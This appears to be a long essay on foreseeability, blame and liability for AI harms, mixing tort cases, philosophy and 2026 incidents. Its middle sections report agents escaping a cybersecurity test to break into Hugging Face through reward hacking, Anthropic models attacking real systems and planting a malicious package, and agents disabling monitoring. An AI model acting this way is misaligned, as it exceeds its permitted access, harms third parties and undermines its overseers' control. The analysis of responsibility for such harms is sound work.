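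## When was a failure unforeseeable, and when merely unforeseen?

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, but not which users it would lie to. Fire insurers similarly expect some houses to burn down every year, but cannot say which ones. A harm can be predictable under one description but not another, which is largely why it is hard to assess a developer's claim that nobody could have seen a failure coming.

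Take the lettuces that looked like thistles. Suppose 10,000 different things could fool the weeding robot's camera, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of turning up on a given farm this year, independently of the others. Nobody could sensibly predict any one of them. But the chance that at least one turns up is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.86.$$

Although nobody could have predicted the slug-proof coating, as the developer says, the farmer is right that the robot was likely to come across something like it.

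### The kind of harm and its details

Judges have long had to choose between such descriptions. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney harbour, spilled furnace oil into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's managers stopped the work, made enquiries, decided that such oil would not burn on open water, and let it resume. Two days later, hot metal set light to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

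The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided in 1961 that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire. The trial judge had found that the company could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. It could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but the judges treated fouling as a different kind of damage. Under an older rule, a careless person had to pay for every direct consequence.

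*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had the opposite outcome. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a canvas tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of them, aged eight, was badly burnt. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burnt.

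Under the resulting rule, a careless person is liable only for a foreseeable kind of harm, but how the harm comes about and its extent need not be foreseeable. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burnt a worker's lip, the burn set off a cancer, and his employer was liable for his death.

Harms can be sorted into kinds in more than one way. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burnt a man standing nearby, because the heat had changed the lid's material in a way that nobody then knew about. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. The man lost, even though the boy in Edinburgh had won his case over burns from an explosion that was also unforeseeable.

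The American legal scholar Clarence Morris illustrated the problem with *Hines v Morrow*, a Texas case from the early 1920s. A railway company had let a mudhole form at a crossing, and a truck got stuck in it. A man was helping to free the truck when his wooden leg sank into the mud and a loop of the tow rope caught his good leg and broke it. Nobody could have foreseen the accident in that much detail. But it can also be described more generally, as a man lawfully using the road who slipped into the company's hole and got hurt trying to get out. The court preferred this version, and he won. A judge who wants to find a harm foreseeable can nearly always do so by leaving out enough details.

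Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on the evidence as well as on how the harm is described. In 1966 the Privy Council considered the *Wagon Mound* fire again, this time in a case brought by the owners of two damaged ships. On different evidence, it held that a competent ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and that ignoring it was careless because the crew could easily have stopped the spill. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue this in the first case, because if the fire was foreseeable, their own welding had been careless too, and under the law at the time that would have defeated their claim.

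One way to limit the choice is to ask what made the conduct careless. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement* of the law of torts, an influential summary for judges, confines liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. For example, leaving lamps beside an open manhole is careless because a child might get burnt, so a burn counts however it happens. The judges in *Doughty* could have argued either way under this rule, but it does exclude descriptions too broad to guide anybody, such as "a learning system may do something harmful", which a developer could act on only by stopping development. From a narrower description, such as "agents that cannot finish a test may go outside it to look for the answers", a developer could work out what to watch for and when to stop the test.

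### Before the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software and prove its success by retrieving a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated virtual computers with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

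OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The table lists the main events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages |
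| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service, which failed | Staff revoked credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew of, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
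| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to stop the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Anyone who had looked at the earlier scores on the test could also have seen that many agents would get stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

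Other parts of the story would have been very hard to predict. The agents used previously unreported flaws in other companies' software and divided the work among themselves. Much of this work was also unnecessary, because most of the agents already had the right answers from an easier form of cheating. But some had read public descriptions of the test and concluded that the marking program would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not improve their scores.

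OpenAI's two August documents differ slightly on the most important point. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, conceding that someone could have acted on the warnings. In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", coming close to admitting fault.

### "Entirely foreseeable" or "unprecedented"?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). In July an OpenAI spokesperson had called it "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Both could be right. Even if no break-in quite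 like this one had happened before, the state can still argue that OpenAI should have expected something of the kind.

The state also relies on OpenAI's record. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The number is alarming, but an incident could have warned OpenAI only if it happened before the attack and someone at the company knew, or should have known, about it. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions some earlier cases, including one at the Wikimedia Foundation, but does not date all of the incidents.

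*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable, because a danger that every laboratory has identified can be foreseen. It is more useful as an argument about care, because OpenAI may not have been unusually careless if careful competitors run similar tests and have similar accidents.

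Two earlier escapes, listed in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, were also public evidence of the danger. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had got out of an isolated environment when told to try, and emailed a researcher. In May, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had got round its restrictions to post results on a public website. Neither model had broken into another company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that the agents in the July incident had pursued the goal they were given, but in an unexpected way. Researchers had known for years about this kind of behaviour, which they call reward hacking.

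Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on the date. In April, an OpenAI engineer might reasonably have thought that the isolation would hold. By 7 July, agents had reached the internet without permission, exchanged forbidden messages and brought down an internal service. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but it had not changed the agents' tendency to search for new ones. If the risk is described as, for example, "stuck agents will get out again and enter computers they have no right to enter", the state has much the stronger argument from that date. OpenAI can fairly say that nobody could have predicted which flaws the agents would use, but that would not help it under the rule in *Hughes*.

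OpenAI could also point out that the people who restarted the tests in July were not those who saw the signs in May. This helps explain the mistake, but it is a weak excuse. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and a careful company arranges for such warnings to be passed on.

Accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out. Stanciuc reports that, by OpenAI's account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In August, however, OpenAI wrote that its own alert on 19 July had led it to the agents, and that it then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, which may have helped OpenAI make the connection. The difference matters because a company that can find its own runaway agents can more credibly say that it was watching them. Even in OpenAI's version, it found them six days after the main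 intrusion ended.

A court may never decide any of this under *Hughes*, because California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety, and seeks court orders and penalties. It has not brought an ordinary negligence claim for damages. State law also bars a developer from using the defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Anthropic's four incidents

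Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September it added a fourth case, from January.

The isolation failed because of a configuration error, a more ordinary cause than at OpenAI. An outside partner had built the tests, and the error left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no such connection. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. According to Anthropic, this model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence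 that they were real.

A misconfigured network is among the most foreseeable causes of an accident. The models' behaviour is harder to classify, and Anthropic changed its mind about it. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning that the models had attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. A court that accepted the July description would ask whether Anthropic should have expected the misconfiguration, while a court that accepted the September description would ask whether Anthropic should have expected Claude to continue despite the evidence.

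Anthropic concedes that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, but writes that these were not a new kind of failure. In a business simulation, an earlier model had found excuses for price-fixing, which it had itself called unethical. Another had searched a computer's processes for users' credentials. The new incidents were worse, and Anthropic says they changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be. In negligence law, underestimating the severity would be a poor defence, because a defendant who could have foreseen the kind of harm usually pays for all of it, as the employer did in *Smith v Leech Brain*.

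Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. At the higher rate, three runs would have a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. The failure was common enough for a test to find in an afternoon, but nobody had written one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It is fair to ask whether Anthropic should have thought of such a test, though the idea looks much more obvious after the incident.

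### Who has a reason to look?

The January case was in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the law gives developers too little reason to look for such failures. People are fairly good at predicting one another because they share bodies, upbringings and common sense. They have no such basis for predicting a system that identifies wolves by the snow in the background, and a chatbot's fluency leads them to think that it reasons as they do. Ordinary users therefore cannot be expected to foresee what these systems will do. The paradox is that developers could foresee much more, given time and money, but have the least incentive to find out.

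Negligence law covers wilful ignorance in principle, because liability depends on what a developer ought to have known. In practice, that standard depends on what a reasonable developer would have discovered, and if no developer looks hard, courts have little to compare anyone with. A developer that does look produces documents that can help a claimant. Boone reports that the state's case in the California suit refers to OpenAI's own disclosure that agents could disable monitoring, and to its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had investigated neither would have given the state less to quote. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so silence has legal risks too.

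Rane proposes to shift the burden to developers through presumptions that a court would accept unless the developer rebutted them. One is that AI systems behave differently from people and less predictably. Another is that nobody should rely on them where their decisions could well harm people. A developer could rebut these by publishing analyses of the full scope of its model's behaviour, having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can check. New uses of an approved model would need further review.

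The advantage is that a developer that had not looked for the failure would lose the case. At present, a claimant must show what the developer should have discovered, largely from records the developer holds.

The second presumption would count against Waymo's driverless cars, despite their good safety record. Today Waymo could probably use that record to rebut the presumption, while competitors that do not publish their mileage would struggle to do so, which seems sensible. But in its early years Waymo had no such evidence, and a strict court could have kept its cars off the roads where they collected that evidence.

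Nobody can analyse the full scope of a chatbot's behaviour. Even OpenAI's simulated conversations miss very rare behaviour, and outsiders lack the private records they would need for a representative sample. If a court required an analysis of the full scope, no developer could rebut the presumption, and developers would in effect pay for all harm, however careful they had been. If the court accepted less, it would have to decide how much testing was enough, as courts already do in negligence cases. The presumption would still help, because the developer would have to produce the evidence.

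The Hugging Face attack presents a different problem because it happened during a test. OpenAI was testing what a model could do before releasing it to the public, which is roughly what Rane wants developers to do. A rule that rewards developers for searching more thoroughly for dangerous behaviour will lead to more such tests with safeguards switched off. The rule would also need to require safe testing, but Rane's grounds for rebuttal are mainly about publishing results and checking them independently.

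### Looking back

Legal realists, who hold that judges often decide on grounds other than the rules they cite, have long suspected that a court first decides who ought to pay and then calls the harm foreseeable. Rane, who is less troubled by this than most critics, cites experiments in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. Hindsight bias is a more general reason to distrust verdicts given afterwards, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely.

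In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they are told it happened. He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Others read the same description but were also told that the British had won, and they put the chance at 57 per cent. A third group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among those not told the result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still could not disregard it.

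Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in a legal setting in 1995. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and only 24 per cent thought a flood likely enough to justify it. Others received the same information about the risk but also learned that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of this group, 57 per cent found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight and asking them to consider how things might have turned out differently made no significant difference.

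These were exercises on paper, and the participants did not deliberate as a real jury does. The bias also varies in size. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues reviewed 95 studies in 2004 and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. But Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found it in federal magistrate judges in 2001, so legal training does not remove it. Monroy expects, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This is a litigation adviser's prediction, but the experiments make it plausible.

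Hindsight can affect the engineers' evidence as well as the verdict. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve a monitor, so the result may exaggerate what it could have caught in July. The same weakness limits Anthropic's simulation as evidence of what its testers should have tried.

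Evidence from before the attack is safer to rely on. People at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access in May, and someone decided on 27 June that the test could continue. The outage looked like a warning in its own right. But OpenAI's staff may also have received dozens of similar alerts that came to nothing, which would have made the important ones much harder to pick out at the time, so a fair court would want to see the false alarms too.

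Developers could make these judgements easier by writing down, before a risky test, what they expect to go wrong and what would make them stop. OpenAI similarly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before checking them. If the staff on call on 27 June had been given a list that included "agents contacting one another", they would not have had to decide from scratch whether the alert mattered, and a judge would not have to guess how they should have interpreted it.

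## Is anyone to blame when nobody could have predicted the harm?

No one could have known that a seed company would sell a lettuce that the weeding robot would classify as a thistle. If the developer had also tested the robot carefully, it would be unfair to blame the developer, the seed company or the farmer for the ruined field. Some philosophers expect learning systems to cause many harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. They call such a case a responsibility gap.

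On most accounts, people are to blame for a harm only if they could control what they did and knew what they were doing, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. A driver whose brakes a stranger has cut can't control the car, and a nurse who injects poison from a bottle labelled as saline doesn't know it is poison, so neither is to blame for a resulting death. Aristotle made an exception for people who cause their own ignorance. A drunk man may not know what he is doing, but he chose to get drunk. Much of the argument about learning systems is over whether their developers, like the drunk man, caused their own ignorance.

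### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines take both control and knowledge away from the people who make and use them. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine gets much of its behaviour from data and from its experience in use, and may store it in a form that nobody can read.
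3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. When it causes harm in a way they could not predict or control, it is not fair to blame them.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
6. So there are harms for which it is not fair to blame anyone.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer's program may have been sound, but the lift has since adjusted itself to the building, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this delay. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it must make some mistakes. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, and would therefore have to change how it deals with the harm they cause.

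Few of Matthias's critics want to blame the machine. His claim about prediction and control is more doubtful. He was especially concerned with machines that keep learning after they are sold, whereas most chatbots keep the same weights until the developer releases a new version. The developer can therefore keep testing the model people are using, which gives it more control than the lift's manufacturer had, but it still cannot interpret the weights or test every input.

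Matthias also dismissed statistics too quickly. He wrote that knowing how well most lifts perform does not help to decide who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. But a developer that knows how often its chatbot recommends a lethal dose can estimate how many people will get that advice, even if it cannot say who, and that knowledge matters when deciding whether the developer is to blame.

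### Sparrow's robot bomber

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has correctly classified them as no threat, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

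The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices are theirs, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer took a risk, as officers do when they fire shells that may land off target. But this weapon chooses its own targets, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for those choices. Punishing the weapon itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and he doubts that any machine will be able to.

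Sparrow likens such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to take the blame. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

Both of Sparrow's comparisons can be used to argue against him. Unlike parents, the makers of a weapon design it, test it and sell it to an army. And most people would blame an officer who sent armed children into a village for the deaths that followed, because he knew he could not control them. Sparrow's argument is also limited to future weapons, since he accepts that officers are responsible for existing ones, as they are for artillery.

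Others have tried to solve the problem within the army. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, locates responsibility in the chain of command, which already divides it among many ranks. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check". Victims' families would then have someone to question, but it is less clear that they could blame that person, since a general who accepts responsibility for a thousand robots behaves no worse if one of them later goes wrong.

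The opposite worry is that commanders will avoid blame too easily. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may use a machine's output as "moral insulation", feeling that the output has authorised killings for which they should take personal responsibility.

### Blame for the release

Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a motorway controls whether anyone is in danger, even though they don't control which car it hits. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made this point about military commanders, and it also applies to developers, who decide whether to release a system even if they cannot control what it does. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

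This reply works well when the release was careless. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict the accident, but that does not excuse her, because she should have done more to prevent one. Similarly, OpenAI's staff could be to blame for restarting the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, even though they did not know which flaws the agents would use.

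The reply does not work when the release was reasonable. Matthias discusses software that checks patients for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A patient who gets a false alarm may go through weeks of fear and expense, even though the designers did the best they could and patients as a group are better off. If releasing the software was the right decision, it is hard to see what anyone did wrong. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Matthias thought, but some of it remains.

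### Is the gap new, and does it matter?

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that people already accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame. For example, a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept this as long as the risk was as low as engineers could make it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bridge builders know what reasonable precautions are, whereas for AI this is still disputed. Their reply is still fair in 2026, when developers set most of their own release criteria.

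Königs doubts that anyone has identified the circumstances in which learning systems create a responsibility gap. There is no gap when someone was careless or malicious, because that person is to blame. He therefore challenges those who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with a learning one.

The weeding robot that went by colour suggests that there is less reason to blame anyone when a fault is hidden in a learned model. If a programmer had written a rule telling the robot to cut every plant that was not bright green, a colleague who read it would have seen the danger to red lettuce, and failing to check the rule would have been careless. A careful engineer can miss the same tendency when it is hidden among millions of weights, even though the resulting failure is the same. A critic could still say that the developer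 should not have chosen a learned model for the job, which brings the argument back to the decision to release the robot.

Königs also argues that any remaining gaps would do little harm, because careless people can still be blamed and so have a reason to take care. This is right in principle, but it requires telling careful developers from careless ones, often from records that only the developer holds. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that a "gap" that troubles nobody is not a gap. This is mostly a dispute about the word, since Königs says explicitly that his definition does not require anyone to want a culprit.

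Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises him as arguing that either some person is responsible for what the machine did, and there is no gap, or nobody is, and the demand for a culprit is mistaken. This is a good answer to someone who insists on punishing somebody, but a poor one to the farmer who lost his crop, because he may want an explanation or an apology more than a culprit.

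### Many people, several gaps

Perhaps the many makers of a large system should share the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a partly automated car whose driver relies on a manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning company, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. When the car crashes, each may have contributed a little and have a decent excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it also arises in large bureaucracies that use no AI.

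Sharing blame helps if several people's small mistakes added up, as those of OpenAI's staff may have done before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company as a whole can then be at fault even if none of them was very careless. But if nobody made a mistake, there is no blame to share, however many people took part.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate wrongly treats the responsibility gap as a single problem. They distinguish four gaps, and the table gives an example of each with a remedy that might help.

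| What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Agreed standards of care, so that falling below them counts as a fault |
| Someone who can explain a decision to the person it affects | A doctor who cannot say why software suggested a diagnosis | Software and training that help doctors to understand the suggestions |
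| An official who can explain a decision to the public | A contractor that will not disclose why its welfare software made mistakes | Contracts that require disclosure |
| People who see it as their job to prevent harm | A manager who thinks only about a product's benefits | Training and clearly assigned duties |

The division is useful because three of these problems can be addressed even when nobody is to blame. But the problems are connected, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new technology or new laws alone. For example, a doctor with perfectly explainable software may still have no time to read the explanation.

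### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that people should sometimes want a responsibility gap for tragic choices, in which any decision means failing someone. During the Covid pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Whoever makes such a choice may feel guilty for years, and others may blame them for it. A machine could weigh the same considerations without suffering, but Danaher thinks that to gain this benefit, people have to resist the urge to blame someone for the result.

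The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who hand a decision to a machine remain as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a good method for making a hard decision is different from making the decision, and can be blameless. He admits that people could misuse his argument to escape blame by delegating decisions to machines, and wants a public discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it.

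That danger is serious, because people seem readier to do wrong when they can delegate the act to a machine. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many of whom could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Danaher's argument is convincing for ventilators, but it does not extend to the weeding robot or a chatbot that recommends a lethal dose, because nobody in those cases faced a tragic choice.

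### Two careful developers

Suppose the two weeding robots that differed only in their random seed came from two equally careful developers before anyone had bred a red lettuce. When a farmer plants the first red lettuces, only the second developer's robot destroys them.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made cases like this famous in 1976 under the name "moral luck". Nagel pointed out that people believe it is fair to judge others only for what they can control, yet judge them by results. He imagined a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only for neglecting the brakes, although he was just as careless.

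Nagel did not think a driver who had done nothing wrong was to blame, and the same goes for both careful developers. The case is harder when two developers both skip the test at dusk but only one has customers who weed at that hour. Some philosophers think the unlucky developer deserves more blame because it has done more damage. Others think both deserve the same blame, and that the damage only draws attention to one of them.

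An experiment by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) supports blaming lucky and unlucky people equally. When people judged a lucky and an unlucky person side by side, the vast majority found them equally blameworthy. People who saw only one of the two cases blamed the unlucky person more, largely because they thought the harm had been more likely. This looks like hindsight bias, and it suggests that the extra blame often comes from misjudging the risk. Judgments about punishment depended more on the outcome than judgments about blame did.

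Even so, the two careful developers are in different positions after the red lettuce. Williams wrote about a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people will try to comfort him by saying it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too easily. Williams called his feeling agent-regret, the regret of someone who caused a harm. It may lead that person to want to make amends. A company cannot feel agent-regret, but the people who run it can, and they can visit the farmer.

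Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people have a duty to answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything right. On this view, the lorry driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. He may have little more to say than that he did his best and failed, but saying nothing would be insulting. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the death does not reflect any judgement he made.

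Kiener says that software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have a duty to guard against crashes by a driverless lorry. He concludes that AI creates too many responsible people instead of too few. In practice, each of them may wait for another to answer for the harm. A developer could prevent this by naming, before release, the person who will answer to anyone the system harms.

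The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave a different reason for holding people to the results of their actions. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), he compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when things turn out better than expected, so they must also accept responsibility when things turn out worse. Over a lifetime, a reasonably capable person gains more from this than they lose. Honoré called it outcome responsibility and distinguished it from blame and legal liability, each of which requires a further reason.

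Honoré's argument fits AI developers well. They announce, and charge for, useful skills that a model learned without being taught, so they can hardly disown the surprises that hurt people. The argument is weaker as an account of fairness between strangers, because the farmer's neighbour may never have placed a bet. Whether outcome responsibility is a reason to make a careful developer pay is a separate question.

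### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap carries the danger that nobody takes the blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that the wrong person may also take too much of it. In a 2019 paper based mainly on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, she described how blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the automated system. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

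The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows how this can happen even when the operator was at fault. The safety driver in the Uber test car, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause. But the board also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. It also did little to check that its operators stayed alert during long, uneventful hours.

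Vasquez received three years' probation for endangerment in 2023. It was fair to blame her, but unfair that nobody else was charged. Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely fails, and relied on her to do it perfectly. The Waymo worker in Michigan who answered "No" to a car's query about a school bus is in a similar position. The worker made the mistake, but Waymo had decided that a child's safety could depend on one remote worker's answer.

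### Whom people blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between humans and machines. They asked participants about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. When the main driver was steering safely and the second took over and caused the crash, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In other cases, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When a human and a machine had both made these mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

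A real jury divided the blame in a similar way in August 2025. A Tesla on Autopilot had killed a young woman in Florida in 2019, after the driver bent down to look for his phone. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) ran four experiments on crashes in partly automated cars, with about 1,000 participants in total. When the automation caused the crash, participants blamed it and its creators more than they blamed a human driver who caused an equivalent crash. In three studies published in December 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind, and warned that companies could use their AI systems as scapegoats.

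People also judge a human user by what the machine did. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the bleed case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73 per cent did when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's success may be some evidence that the bleed was visible, so the difference may be partly reasonable. Still, a doctor who overrules a system that often raises false alarms will sometimes be wrong for good reasons. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist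 when they knew the system's error rate.

These experiments help to predict how juries and newspapers will react, so a developer who wants to avoid a moral crumple zone should take them seriously. But they cannot show who deserves blame, because participants read only a few sentences about imaginary people, and their answers change with details that have little to do with how carefully anyone acted. Many participants also blame machines, which can neither understand the blame nor respond to it. Widespread agreement would not make a machine blameworthy, just as a whole village's approval would not have made pigs guilty when European courts tried them for killing children.

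## Is it fair to make developers pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented?

A careful developer whose robot cuts down a field of lettuces may not be to blame, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Under negligence, the rule for most accidents, the farmer bears it, even though the accident was no more his fault than the developer's. Under strict liability, the developer pays despite having been careful. The choice of rule can also affect which systems developers release.

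### How much care is reasonable?

In January 1944, a barge full of flour broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank. The bargee who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Three years later, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He wrote that this depended on the burden of the precaution ($B$), the probability of an accident without it ($P$) and the size of the loss ($L$). The owner was careless if

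$$B<PL.$$

Hand decided that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

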